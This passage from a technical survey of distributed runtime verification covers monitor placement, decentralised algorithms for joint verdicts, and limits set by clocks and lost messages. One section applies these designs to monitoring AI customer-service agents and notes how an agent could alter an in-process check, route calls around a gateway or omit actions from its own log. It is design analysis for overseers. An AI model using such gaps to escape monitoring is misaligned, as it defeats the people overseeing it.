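where W is the highest safe steam rate and M₁ and M₂ are the lowest and highest safe water levels. When a value reaches its limit, there is just enough time to shut the boiler down.

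To see what each architecture does, suppose the highest safe level is 80, the water is at 85, and the level sensor reports to four computers over a shared bus. The signal is weak, so three computers receive 85 and the fourth receives 75.

A bus monitor receives its own single reading. It reports the violation if that reading is 85 and reports nothing if the reading is 75. Either way, it does not detect that the computers disagree. Goodloe and Pike reject this architecture for the boiler because it cannot detect Byzantine faults.

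With a dedicated bus, the computers forward the values they received to the monitor, which gets 85, 85, 85 and 75. It can then report both the disagreement and the probable breach. This works only if the monitor has no faults. Goodloe and Pike consider this assumption reasonable because checking the limits is simple. Checksums help detect copies that changed in transit.

If each computer has its own monitor, the monitors exchange the four values and vote for 85. If any one monitor stops, a majority of the other three still votes for 85. This protects the boiler against the failure of one monitor, but its engineers must build and verify a voting system.

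None of the three would help if the sensor were stuck at 50 while the water rose. All four computers would receive 50, and every monitor would report that the boiler was safe. A monitor would need independent evidence, such as a level estimated from the water pumped in and the steam released.

### Combining local and central monitors

*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) found that most work in the field assumes a single monitor that receives every event. Designers can reduce the traffic to that monitor by doing some of the checking locally. In one design that Goodloe and Pike describe, a monitor at each node checks safety properties against that node's trace and reports violations to a central diagnosis engine. The engine combines the reports, tries to locate the source of the error and steers the system to a safe state.

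Central diagnosis is useful because the node that reports a violation may not have caused it. If a pump stops, the boiler's monitor may report low water while the pump's monitor reports lost power, and together the reports suggest that the fault is at the pump. However, the central diagnosis engine receives only local verdicts, so it can miss a violation that breaks no local property. For example, two pumps could each stay below their own power limit but together exceed the supply's limit.

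Monitors can be arranged in a tree with several levels and pass their results upwards, as Wotawa and Lewitschnig propose. *Bringing Runtime Verification Home* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) applies hierarchical monitoring to smart homes. In such a tree, a monitor for each room might report to a monitor for the whole house, which would check properties that involve several rooms.

Where to place a monitor also depends on the shape of the network. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) recommends a central monitor for a star-shaped network, where every node has a direct link to the centre. In a ring, observations would have to pass through many nodes to reach a central monitor, so it may be better to move the monitoring task, with its accumulated information, from node to node. A tree of monitors suits a hierarchical network. Its messages can stay the same size as the system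 grows, but the delay increases with the depth of the tree.

Monitors can also be placed at different levels along the path of data through a single machine. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) used one monitor to check the sensor data of a car's emergency braking system and another to check its controller. Both ran on an FPGA separate from the controller. In a simulation, the researchers twice falsified the car's speed relative to an obstacle. The controller compensated and the car avoided a collision, so the car's behaviour gave little sign of the attack. The data monitor still detected it, because its rule allowed the speed to change by at most 1 metre per second between readings a tenth of a second apart. Detecting a fault inside the controller would typically require the other monitor.

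### Sharing a central state

Monitors can also stay local and share a central record. Ahrendt, Henrio and Oortwijn (2019), in *Who is to Blame?*, built a tool that supports this arrangement, which they call orchestrated monitoring. Each computer has its own monitor, and a central object holds the global state, which the monitors read and update. The central object can have a monitor of its own. If it becomes overloaded, designers can use a hierarchy of such objects, each serving a subset of the monitors. (El-Hokayem and Falcone use "orchestration" for something else, a central monitor that receives all the observations.)

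Suppose a bank has two servers and allows each customer only one active login. If each server's monitor lists only the logins on its own server, a customer could log in once on each without either monitor detecting the violation. If both monitors use a central list, the monitor on the second server can detect it, but both monitors then depend on that list being available and must update it in a consistent order.

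Some systems are too large for so much communication. For these, Ahrendt and colleagues divide responsibility between an agent and its environment, using the verdicts "my fault" and "not my fault". In their banking example, a client must log in before withdrawing money. If the bank's server receives a withdrawal request without a login, its monitor gives the verdict "not my fault". The client's monitor detects the same violation when the client makes the request, and the two monitors never exchange messages.

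This approach was tried on a distributed key-value store, in which many computers each hold part of the data and forward requests for the rest. Each computer's monitor records the keys stored on or passed through that computer. If a forwarded search wrongly reports that a key is missing, the monitor attributes the error to the environment, and an investigator can check the next computer along the route. The chain should end at a computer whose monitor has recorded "my fault".

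The experiments found no violations, so the method has not yet been shown to work on real faults. People must check by hand that each monitor's assumptions about its neighbours match what the neighbours' monitors guarantee, and must also trace blame from one component to the next by hand. A monitor cannot distinguish an error in another computer from an error in communication. Ahrendt and colleagues left measuring the overhead to future work.

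### Rovers and spacecraft

Remote agents are hard to monitor with any of these arrangements because engineers cannot run a cable to them and their radio links may be slow or intermittent. A central monitor on the ground depends on those links for every observation. Onboard monitors receive local data quickly but still depend on the links when a property involves other agents.

*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues) describes Troupe, a NASA project in which a fleet of rovers map their surroundings together. The programs on each rover communicate over a software bus, and each program can subscribe to the messages it needs. The Copilot and R2U2 monitors run as separate programs that subscribe to this bus, so the engineers did not have to change the rover's control code. This is essentially a bus monitor in software. The monitors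 still use the rover's processor, so R2U2 runs only once a second to limit the load. A separate processor could reduce the load further.

A telemetry program sends the monitors' results to a ground control station, where operators can follow measures such as how often a rover's position estimate has been wrong. These measures support the safety argument for the mission. For example, the argument includes an initial estimate that two checks on position data would each stop 99% of large errors, and results from operation can show whether that was too optimistic. Software on the rover can also use the monitors' results to choose its next action without waiting for the ground station.

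In the published test, the researchers left one rover on a table for a minute, then moved it around. The Copilot monitor reported violations when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. The test shows that the onboard monitors and the ground display work together, but it provides no evidence about properties of the whole fleet.

Kempa, Cramer and Frank (2022), in *Swarm Mentality*, address such properties in a preliminary NASA design for four spacecraft flying in a line. Each has a radio link to its neighbours and can receive signals from up to seven GPS satellites, from which it selects some to observe. The requirement for the swarm is that at least one spacecraft observes every visible GPS signal. In temporal logic, this is

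F[0,5] (for every GPS satellite g: visible(g) → observed(g))

The bound allows a delay of up to five time steps, which leaves time for radio transmission and prevents alarms about brief gaps.

Engineers write this formula once for the whole swarm, and software generates a monitor for each spacecraft from it. The software expands visible(g) into "spacecraft 0, 1, 2 or 3 can receive g", does the same for observed(g), and then marks each value as local or remote. All four monitors evaluate the same formula, but a value that is local on one spacecraft is remote on the other three. For each of 32 GPS satellites, a monitor reads eight values and performs nine logical operations. Combining the results takes 31 more operations and the time delay takes one, for a total of 32 × (8 + 9) + 31 + 1 = 576 reads and operations, few enough for a real-time system.

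When a monitor needs a value from another spacecraft, it uses the last one it received. The spacecraft already exchange this information to divide up the observations, so monitoring should add little radio traffic. But if spacecraft 3 reports that it is observing satellite 12 and then loses contact, the monitor on spacecraft 0 may keep counting satellite 12 as observed, even if spacecraft 3 has stopped observing it. Expiry times on messages would limit this error. Kempa and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is not robust to missing information.

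In a test of the coverage property on a simulated mission with real GPS data, the swarm observed an average of 93.31% of the visible signals and satisfied the requirement for 81.99% of the simulation. The spacecraft were deliberately allowed to give up some coverage for more valuable observations, so the lower figure does not mean that the monitor performed badly. The reported results do not include how often monitors on different spacecraft reached different verdicts, which would be important for using the design in flight.

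The design also includes properties that only part of the swarm must satisfy, such as "at least 75% of the spacecraft have batteries above 80%". Spacecraft can also outvote a member whose report about itself conflicts with what the others observe. A later version might send the result of part of a formula instead of all its inputs, because repeating one value over a poor link may work better than sending many.

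### AI agents

The same choices arise when a company runs several AI agents, though this is an inference from the aerospace designs, not a finding by Goodloe and Pike or the other researchers. Suppose ten customer-service agents can each refund up to $100 per order, and together they can refund at most $1,000 a day. The per-order limit is a local property, and the daily limit is a global one.

A check inside each agent's process, like AgentSpec's, resembles a monitor that shares a computer with the process it monitors. It can use the agent's full history and block a refund above $100 before the agent makes it. It cannot enforce the limit on the daily total unless the checks share a counter, which makes this orchestrated monitoring. A crash may disable both the agent and the check, and an agent that can run code might be able to alter the check, which is an isolation problem. Adding the check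 also requires changing and retesting the agent's software.

A shared gateway receives all tool calls before they reach the payment system. Like a bus monitor, it evaluates agents by the messages they send, but it can also hold a message back. It can enforce the daily refund limit if it handles refunds one at a time. Suppose the agents have already refunded $950 and two requests for $50 arrive together. If the gateway checks both before recording either, it will approve both, bringing the total to $1,050. The gateway adds some delay to every call, and designers must decide in advance whether its failure will stop all the agents or let their calls through unchecked. It also misses any action that bypasses it, such as a script contacting the payment system directly.

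A service that reads all the agents' logs is closer to the single monitor with a dedicated bus. It can compare the agents and add up their refunds without delaying them, but it detects an excessive total only after the refunds have been paid. It also depends on complete logs. If an agent writes its own log and omits a refund, the service will undercount unless it also receives records from the payment system. If the service goes down, the agents keep running, but the total goes unchecked until it returns.

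The table compares these arrangements. "Disturbance" means the harm that monitoring can do to the system's operation.

| Arrangement | Added hardware or software | View | Failure | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the system's bus | One monitor | Messages on the bus, as one receiver gets them | Misses internal errors and disagreements between receivers | A babbling monitor can crowd out messages |
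| Single monitor, dedicated bus | One monitor, a second bus and code in each process | Copies of messages and state from all processes | One fault in the monitor or its bus can affect every verdict | Sending copies takes processor time |
| Monitor at each process | A monitor per process and a network between them | Local data, and global data through exchange | Survives some monitor failures, but complexity adds errors | Little with a separate network; delays if monitors use the system's bus |
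| Local monitors with central diagnosis | Local monitors and a diagnosis engine | Local traces and a central collection of verdicts | Can miss global violations that break no local property | Reports use bandwidth; a wrong diagnosis can trigger wrong steering |
| Tree of monitors | Monitors at several levels | Wider at each higher level, with less detail | A failed monitor can cut off the branch below it | Traffic between levels |
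| Local monitors with a shared state | Local monitors and a central object | Local traces and the shared record | Loss or corruption of the shared record affects all monitors | Agents may wait while monitors use the record |
| Check inside each AI agent's process | Code in each agent | One agent's actions and history | Can fail with the agent or be altered by it | Delays or wrongly blocks that agent's actions |
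| Shared gateway for tool calls | A service between agents and tools | Calls from all agents that go through it | Misses calls that go around it | Delays every call; an outage can stop all agents |
| Service reading all agents' logs | Log collection and an analysis service | Recorded actions of all agents | Misses unrecorded actions and reports late | Little, apart from the cost of logging |

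## How distributed monitors reach a joint verdict

In the steam boiler example, the distributed monitors exchanged all their readings to judge a global property. That may cost too much on a network that is busy with other work. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the example of a car that warns its driver if anyone travels without a seat belt above a certain speed. For n seats, the requirement is

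G (speed_low ∨ ((occupied₁ → belted₁) ∧ … ∧ (occupiedₙ → beltedₙ)))

The sensors share a bus with components whose messages must not be late. Sending every reading to a central monitor would load that bus constantly, even though the seats do not matter at low speed. Bauer and Falcone therefore looked for a way to send less and still reach every verdict a central monitor would.

### Rewriting the requirement after each observation

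Their method builds on formula progression, a technique that researchers in automated planning also use. After each observation, the monitor rewrites the requirement into what must still hold from the next step on. If P(φ, σ) is the new form of the formula φ after the observation σ, the main rules are

P(p, σ) = true if p is in σ, and false otherwise
P(X φ, σ) = φ
P(F φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∨ F φ
P(G φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∧ G φ

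where p is a simple statement such as "the drone replies" and X means "in the next step". For "and", "or" and "not", the monitor rewrites each part separately.

Take the earlier requirement that a drone answer its ground station within two steps, G (request → F≤2 reply). Suppose the station sends a request and no reply comes in the same step. The requirement becomes

F≤1 reply ∧ G (request → F≤2 reply)

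The first part requires the drone to send the outstanding reply, with one step less left to do so, and the second covers all later requests. If the drone replies in the next step, the first part becomes true and drops out of the formula. If two more steps pass without a reply, the first part becomes false, and so does the whole formula.

The formula serves the same purpose as the state in Ferrando's abstract machine, because it holds everything about the past that can still affect the verdict. Once it reduces to "true" or "false", the verdict is final. But the formula can grow with every observation, so the monitor has to keep simplifying it.

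### Bauer and Falcone's algorithm

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, must all be in position at the same moment at least once. Let a mean that drone A is in position, and likewise for b and c. The requirement φ is then F (a ∧ b ∧ c). Each drone has its own monitor, which observes only that drone.

Ordinary progression fails here because monitor A never receives b or c, so it would count both as false and never confirm the requirement. For a property such as G (a ∧ b), the same mistake would immediately cause a false alarm. Bauer and Falcone therefore change the rule for simple statements. If a statement concerns the monitor's own drone, the monitor replaces it with true or false as before. If it concerns another drone, the monitor records an obligation about the past for another monitor to settle, such as "b held at tick 0", written here as b@0. (Bauer and Falcone's notation counts ticks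 back from the present, which is equivalent.) Every monitor keeps a short history of its own observations so that it can settle such obligations later.

At each tick of the clock, a monitor goes through these steps:

1. It reads the latest observation of its own drone.
2. It joins any formulas that have arrived from other monitors to its own formula with "and".
3. It progresses the result, using its stored history to settle obligations about its own drone.
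4. If the result is true or false, it announces that verdict.
5. Otherwise it looks for the oldest unsettled obligation about the past and sends the whole formula to the monitor that can settle it. If several are equally old, a fixed order among the monitors decides.
6. If it has sent its formula, it keeps only a blank in its place until another formula arrives. If there was no past obligation, it sends nothing and keeps the formula.

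In the following run, drones A and B are in position at tick 0, all three drones are in position at tick 1, and none is in position after that. The table lists each monitor's formula after progression.

| Tick | In position | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | (b@0 ∧ c@0) ∨ φ | (a@0 ∧ c@0) ∨ φ | φ | A to B, B to A |
| 1 | A, B, C | c@0 ∨ (b@1 ∧ c@1) ∨ φ | c@0 ∨ (a@1 ∧ c@1) ∨ φ | (a@1 ∧ b@1) ∨ φ | A to C, B to C, C to A |
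| 2 | none | b@1 ∨ φ | blank | (a@1 ∧ b@1) ∨ φ | A to B, C to A |
| 3 | none | b@1 ∨ φ | true | blank | |

At tick 0, monitor C can rule out that tick because its own drone is out of position. Monitors A and B cannot, so each sends its formula to the other. At tick 1, monitor A settles a@0 in the formula from B, but c@0 remains open, so it sends the formula on to C. Monitor B does the same. Monitor C has now observed its drone in position and sends a formula to check the other two drones, starting with A.

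At tick 2, monitor C rejects c@0 and confirms c@1. Monitor A confirms a@1 in the formula it received from C, leaving only b@1, and sends the result to B. At tick 3, monitor B's history shows that drone B was in position at tick 1, so the formula becomes true. By then the drones have been out of position for two ticks.

The monitors sent seven messages. If each drone had reported to a separate central monitor at every tick, six would have been enough.

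### Assumptions and the bound on delay

The algorithm requires all monitors to act in step on a common clock. It assumes that computation takes no time and that every message arrives by the next tick. A monitor may send one message per tick and receive one from each of the others. No message is lost, no monitor fails, and each simple statement belongs to exactly one agent. These are strong conditions, but Bauer and Falcone point out that some safety-critical networks, such as the FlexRay bus for cars, are built to provide this kind of timing. Designers can also make the tick long enough for computation and transmission to finish within it.

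Under these conditions, Bauer and Falcone prove that any verdict the monitors reach matches the one a central monitor would reach from the full trace. They also prove that, with n monitors, the verdict comes at most n ticks after the central monitor's. A formula waits for at most n − 1 other monitors, and the monitors settle the oldest obligation first, with a fixed order for ties, so no obligation waits indefinitely. For the same reason, a monitor needs to store only its last n observations. With three drones, the bound is three ticks, and the run above took two.

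The bound on the delay is measured in ticks, so a designer who lengthens the tick to make the timing assumptions true also lengthens the possible delay. Ten monitors could reach a verdict up to 50 milliseconds later than an ideal central monitor if the tick is 5 milliseconds, and up to ten seconds later if the tick is one second.

### Messages and delay in the first experiments

Bauer and Falcone tested the algorithm in a simulator, DecentMon, with three components that each had one simple statement to report. For comparison, they simulated a central monitor that received a message from every component at every tick. They generated 1,000 random formulas of each size from 1 to 6. For example, G (a ∧ b) ∨ F c has size 2.

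For formulas of size 6, the central monitor needed 35.4 messages on average and the distributed monitors 9.9. Across all sizes, the distributed monitors sent between 24% and 28% as many messages as the central one. They reached their verdicts between 0.27 and 0.56 ticks later on average, well below the bound of three ticks, presumably because one monitor can often settle a formula alone, as monitor A can if the requirement is F a.

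Bauer and Falcone also used nine kinds of formula that are common in practice, such as "p never happens" and "s always follows p", and the savings in messages were larger. For formulas stating that something always holds, the average fell from 291 messages to 11. The smallest proportional saving was for chains of responses, from 1,744 messages to 378. The average delay never exceeded 0.63 ticks.

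The simulated central monitor received all observations instantly, whereas a real one would have to wait for messages, so the delay figures, if anything, understate how well the distributed monitors compare. The message counts, however, make the distributed monitors look better than they should, for two reasons. First, components in the central arrangement sent reports even when nothing had changed, which raised its count. Second, the counts ignore message size. A component's report to the central monitor needs only a few bits, whereas the distributed monitors send whole formulas, which can become very long.

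### Passing on observations instead of formulas

Cornebize and Falcone (2014), in *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages*, addressed both problems. They made the central monitor a stronger baseline by having components report only changes, and they measured bits as well as messages. They also replaced the formula with a finite automaton like Ferrando's. This avoids formula growth and allows some properties that linear temporal logic cannot express, such as "a happens at every even step".

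A monitor with partial information may not know which state the automaton is in, so it keeps the set Q of all states that are still possible. Suppose it has reports from some of the agents, and σ is what they reported together. If δ gives the automaton's next state, the new set is

Q′ = {δ(q, σ′) : q ∈ Q and σ′ agrees with σ for the agents that have reported}

For the three drones, the automaton has two states, "not yet" and "done". If monitor A observes its drone in position, both states remain possible. If monitor C observes its drone out of position, only "not yet" remains possible, whatever the other drones do. The monitors pass their observations, and any state they have established, around a ring. A monitor announces a verdict when all its remaining possible states have that verdict.

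Messages may now arrive late, and communication can stop for long periods, but no message may be lost and the agents still need a common clock. The bound of n ticks now holds provided that the monitors communicate as often as they receive observations and that every monitor may start a message. In the main experiments, only some monitors, called leaders, could start one. Cornebize and Falcone report that making every monitor a leader reduced the average delay and memory use by a factor of 1.5 for several kinds of formula, but doubled the number of messages.

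The table gives average results for some of their tests. Each row again covers three components and 1,000 formulas. Delay is the number of ticks after the central monitor's verdict.

| Formulas | Central: messages, bits | Progression: messages, bits, delay | Automaton: messages, bits, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, size 1 | 3.49, 10.4 | 1.13, 87.2, 0.32 | 3.73, 23.8, 1.28 |
| Random, size 6 | 90.9, 272 | 47.3, 284,000, 0.76 | 116, 1,180, 1.66 |
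| Something always holds | 10.3, 31 | 5.92, 2,750, 0.76 | 30.9, 379, 1.79 |
| One event follows another | 959, 2,870 | 425, 337,000, 0.32 | 1,070, 9,760, 0.7 |

Progression still sends the fewest messages, but for random formulas of size 6 it sends about 240 times as many bits as the automaton method. The gap widens on longer runs. In one test with 10,000 observations, progression sent 367 messages averaging about 59,000 bits each and took 4.7 seconds. The automaton method sent 3,258 messages averaging 18 bits and took 0.064 seconds. It also needed far less memory, at most 14.4 bits on average for any kind of formula, compared with up to 28,200 for progression, but its delay was longer, usually by about one tick.

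Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum (2018), in *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique*, kept the temporal formula but avoided sending it. Before operation, every monitor breaks the formula into a tableau, a tree whose branches are the different ways of satisfying it, and numbers the parts in the same way. During operation, the monitors send only the numbers of some parts and their truth values. They send in a fixed rotation, so each can work out which values the next one already has and leave them out.

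One short message can also convey several facts. Suppose monitor A observes a₁ and a₂ and reports that a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ b ∧ ¬c is undecided. If a₁ had been false or a₂ true, monitor A would have reported the whole expression as false. Monitor B can therefore infer that a₁ is true and a₂ is false.

On the nine common kinds of formula, the better of two rotations reduced the number of bits by a factor of 2 to 20 compared with progression. It sent more messages in eight of the nine cases, for example 515 instead of 425 when one event must follow another. The message counts and memory figures for progression are identical to those Cornebize and Falcone had already published, so they probably come from different formulas and traces, which would make these comparisons less reliable. The experiments did not include a central monitor.

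Another method, from *Efficient LTL Decentralized Monitoring Framework Using Formula Simplification Table* (Bataineh, Rosenblum and Reynolds, 2018), ranks the simple statements in a formula by how much they affect the outcome, so that monitors can send the important ones first. To rank a statement, it lets each of the others be true, false or unknown, and calculates the share of combinations in which the statement still matters. In a ∨ (b ∧ c), a matters in eight of the nine combinations, since it is irrelevant only when b and c are both true. Statements b and c each matter in four of nine. If monitors can send only one value, a is the best choice.

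### When a central monitor sends less

Bauer and Falcone's monitors send at most n messages per tick, which is what a central monitor receives if all n agents always report. They can therefore send more messages in total only if they take extra ticks to reach a verdict, as in the drone example. If agents report only changes to the central monitor, the distributed monitors can send more even without extra ticks. In a fleet whose drones stay in position for hours, a central monitor receives almost no messages, while distributed monitors may still be sending each other obligations.

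In Cornebize and Falcone's tables, the central monitor sent fewer messages than the automaton method in 13 of 15 rows, and fewer bits than either distributed method in all 15. This contradicts their statement that the automaton method's messages were "most often lower" in number and size than the central monitor's. One of the other two rows for message count is doubtful, because the distributed monitors reach a verdict after 35.5 observations on average and the central monitor after 50.8. A sound distributed monitor cannot be faster than a central one that receives every observation immediately.

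Whether messages or bits matter more depends on the network. Each real message carries a header with addresses and other control data, which these experiments did not count. If the header takes h bits, the total traffic is the number of content bits plus h times the number of messages. For random formulas of size 1, progression then causes less traffic than the central monitor when

87.2 + 1.13h < 10.4 + 3.49h

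which is true for headers of more than about 33 bits. For formulas of size 6, the header would have to exceed about 6,500 bits. Progression is therefore attractive for simple properties on networks with a high cost per message, and a poor choice for complicated ones. The results all come from simulations with three components and artificial traces, so they are a weak guide to large fleets.

### Orchestration, migration and choreography

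These methods differ in which monitor decides the verdict. El-Hokayem and Falcone use "orchestration" for a method in which one central monitor reaches the verdict alone. In a migration, such as Bauer and Falcone's algorithm, the formula passes between monitors, and each evaluates as much of it as it can. In a choreography, the monitors divide the property among themselves. Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum describe a version by Colombo and Falcone in which the monitors form a tree, and each sends its result for part of the formula to the monitor above it.

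If a message again takes one tick and the deciding monitor of the orchestration is on drone C, drones A and B report to it at ticks 0 and 1, and it confirms the requirement at tick 2, after four messages. In a choreography, monitor A could report to B, which judges a ∧ b and sends the result to C, which checks whether c held at the same tick. The verdict then comes at tick 3, after five messages. Migration also took until tick 3 but needed seven messages.

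Orchestration works best in this example partly because the fleet is so small. With 30 drones, one monitor would have to handle 29 reports per tick. A tree spreads this work, since a monitor for a group of ten handles only that group's reports. The total number of messages stays the same, because every monitor except the top one still sends one upwards. That total falls if the monitors report only changes, because a group's result changes only when its last drone arrives or the first one leaves. A tree helps much less with a property that does not divide into such groups.

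Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez, in *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems*, compare the trade-offs more generally. Orchestration keeps the monitor's logic simple, but it moves large amounts of data to one place and exposes private information in transit. Choreography keeps data local, but it requires someone to decompose the property correctly, and the agents' computers must have spare capacity and allow monitoring code to run on them. Migration suits systems that change during operation, because a monitor can move to a location that was unknown at the start.

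### Whether distribution loses detecting power

If messages are reliable, distributed monitors can in principle detect every violation a central monitor can, because they could forward everything they observe to one monitor. They can miss violations when they cannot communicate enough. Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum point to an earlier method by Sen and colleagues, in which monitors send no messages of their own and attach their information to messages the agents already exchange. If the agents rarely communicate, some violations go undetected.

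It is harder to show that an automatic construction of distributed monitors loses nothing. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties*. Hyperproperties are requirements on a set of traces rather than a single trace. One example is a form of consensus in which, at every step, if one agent performs action a, at least one other agent must too. If three agents begin with a, b and b, the property is already violated because only the first performs a, but no agent's own trace reveals the violation. Another example is non-interference, a security requirement that for every trace there must be another with the same low-security behaviour and no high-security actions, so that nobody can infer secret actions from public ones.

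Aceto and colleagues define two ways of turning a formula into monitors. One produces a central monitor that reads all the traces, and the other produces a monitor for each trace and the messages these monitors exchange. They prove that both are sound, meaning their verdicts are always correct, and that both eventually report every violation. Neither is guaranteed to confirm every property that holds.

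Aceto and colleagues' proof for the distributed monitors shows that they are weakly bisimilar to the central one, which means that each can match whatever the other does if we ignore the messages exchanged internally. For any formula that both constructions accept, the distributed monitors can therefore detect as much as the central one. The result covers a fixed number of agents and concerns only verdicts, so the distributed monitors may still need more messages or more time.

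Both constructions exclude formulas with a least fixed point, the operator that this logic uses to state that something must eventually happen. The distributed construction also excludes any formula that chooses an agent afresh inside a repeated part. It can still handle non-interference, because that formula picks the two traces once, at the beginning, and then compares them step by step. In the consensus property, the "other agent" that performs a may be a different one at each step, so only the central construction can produce a monitor for it. A 2025 extended version of the paper adds full proofs and covers one more operator in the distributed construction, but this restriction remains.

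The restriction seems to come from the construction rather than from distribution itself. Three monitors could check the consensus property by exchanging their agents' actions at every step and reporting a violation whenever exactly one agent performed action a. An engineer could write these monitors by hand, but would then have to prove them correct without the general theorem.

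## Limits set by clocks, lost messages and faulty parts

Most of the algorithms for joint verdicts assume a common clock, messages that always arrive and monitors that never fail. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* finds that most research on distributed monitoring assumes that computers do not crash and that the network does not lose, corrupt, duplicate or reorder messages. Without these assumptions, some questions about a running system have no definite answer, wherever the monitors are.

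### No monitor outside the system

Goodloe and Pike argue that monitors are additional processes in the distributed system, so any theoretical limit on what such processes can find out also applies to monitors. For example, if a message can take arbitrarily long to arrive, a monitor cannot determine whether a silent drone has crashed or its message is slow, however long it waits. Goodloe and Pike describe a design by Chandra and Toueg in which every node keeps a list of nodes it suspects have crashed. The lists may include working nodes and may differ from each other, but under certain conditions the nodes can still reach agreement. Hard real-time systems avoid the problem by guaranteeing a maximum delay, after which silence counts as a failure.

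A central monitor at a ground station cannot always determine the order of events on different drones, even if it has an atomic clock and a dedicated channel from every drone. The clock gives the exact time at which a message arrives, but not the time of the event it describes. If messages take between 20 and 30 milliseconds to arrive, the monitor can place each event only within a 10-millisecond interval. Two events on different drones could therefore have happened in either order if their messages arrive less than 10 milliseconds apart. Better channels would shorten this interval but not eliminate it. Goodloe and Pike call the advantages of such a monitor differences of degree, since engineers could in principle give any other process the same clock and channels.

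The thesis therefore holds, but a difference of degree can still decide whether a monitor is useful. One of Goodloe and Pike's own examples shows this. Some flight systems rely on each local clock C gaining or losing at most a small fraction ρ of real time. Apart from rounding to whole ticks, the condition is

(1 − ρ)(t₁ − t₂) ≤ C(t₁) − C(t₂) ≤ (1 + ρ)(t₁ − t₂)

for any real times t₁ ≥ t₂. Goodloe and Pike conclude that a monitor cannot check this directly because it has no better access to real time than the computer it monitors, provided that their clocks are equally accurate. A monitor with a much better clock could detect a badly drifting one. It still could not judge a drift smaller than its own error and the variation in message delay.

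### Verdicts near a deadline

Even synchronised clocks differ slightly, which is called clock skew. Goodloe and Pike consider two processes that sample the same wire at the same time by their own clocks. If the signal crosses the detection threshold between the two samples, only one process detects it. One may then report the sender as faulty while the other reports nothing, although every component is working.

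Clock differences can also prevent a monitor from determining whether a deadline was met. Suppose a drone must answer its ground station within 2 seconds. The station's clock shows 10.00 when it sends the request, and the drone's clock shows 11.97 when it replies. If the two clocks can differ by up to 0.05 seconds, the reply took between 1.92 and 2.02 seconds, so it may or may not have been late. For a measured interval m, a deadline D and a maximum skew ε, the reply was on time if m + ε ≤ D and late if m − ε > D. Otherwise, the correct verdict is "inconclusive".

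A monitor that must answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong in this range, but its designers can choose which kind of error it makes. If it raises an alarm whenever m exceeds D − ε, it catches every late reply but also flags some punctual ones. If it raises an alarm only when m exceeds D + ε, it never flags a punctual reply but misses some late ones. The station could also time both events on its own clock. That removes the skew but adds the reply's travel time, which may be longer and less predictable than the skew.

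### Consistent cuts

When a property concerns several agents, the monitor must determine which of their states occurred at the same time. Suppose two drones must never be in a landing corridor together. Each drone records when it entered and left using its own clock, and the two clocks may disagree.

Without reliable clocks, a monitor can order events by cause and effect. One event happened before another if it came earlier on the same agent, if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other in this sense.

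A cut consists of an initial part of each agent's log. It is consistent if, for every event it contains, it also contains everything that happened before that event. A cut that includes the receipt of a message but not its sending is inconsistent, because the system could never have been in that state. A consistent cut is therefore a global state the run could have passed through, though it may not have.

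The number of consistent cuts grows quickly. With four agents, ten events each and no messages, each agent may have completed anything from zero to ten events, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 consistent cuts. If events happen one at a time, the 40 events could have occurred in 40!/(10!)⁴, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, different orders. Messages reduce the number of consistent cuts. Two drones with two events each have nine cuts, but only five are consistent if drone A's second event sends a message and drone B's first event receives it.

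A central monitor has this problem too. In *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (Nazarpour, Falcone and colleagues, 2017), a central observer receives events from several schedulers, which are programs that each coordinate a group of components. Every event carries a vector clock, a list with one counter per scheduler that records the latest event known from each. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other's matching counter and at least one is smaller.

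The observer builds a lattice from these events. The lattice is a grid with one axis for each scheduler, and every path through it is a global trace that could have produced the events received. At each point, the observer stores the rewritten requirements that remain after the different paths to it, and it merges paths with the same remaining requirement so that it does not have to follow each one separately. It also deletes points it no longer needs. In the experiments by Nazarpour and colleagues, this kept the lattice from growing with the number of events.

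### How a bound on skew helps

Clock synchronisation software such as the Network Time Protocol can keep clocks within a known distance ε of each other. *Runtime Verification of Partially Synchronous Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Momtaz, 2023) uses this bound to order more events. An event at local time t on one agent happened before an event at local time t′ on another if t + ε < t′. Only events whose local times differ by at most ε can remain unordered. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) applies the same rule to stream equations.

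Suppose the four agents each record one event per second for ten seconds, and the skew is at most half a second. All four events of one second must then come before any event of the next. Within each second, any subset of the agents may have recorded their events, which gives 16 combinations. The combination in which all four have done so is also the starting point for the next second, so there are 10 × 15 + 1 = 151 consistent cuts out of 14,641. With a maximum skew of 1.5 seconds, an agent can be up to two events ahead of another, and the number of consistent cuts rises to 601.

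Because events far apart in time have a known order, a monitor can also process a long trace in short segments. Momtaz did this with simulated drones whose clocks differed by at most a millisecond. Checking two seconds of flight took 4.5 seconds as a single segment but 0.55 seconds as 20 segments, fast enough to keep up with the drones. In a test with cars, using a known limit on acceleration to discard irrelevant parts of the trace made checking a further 10 to 15 times faster.

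A monitor's verdicts can still be inexact when clock skew is bounded. Momtaz modelled two cars that repeatedly came too close to each other over half an hour. With a maximum skew of 0.05 seconds, the monitor reported 13 violations, 6 real and 7 false. With a maximum skew of 0.5 seconds, it reported 89, of which 86 were false. It missed no violations in either case but raised false alarms because it reports a violation if any possible alignment of the clocks contains one. The cars spent much of their time near the distance limit, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

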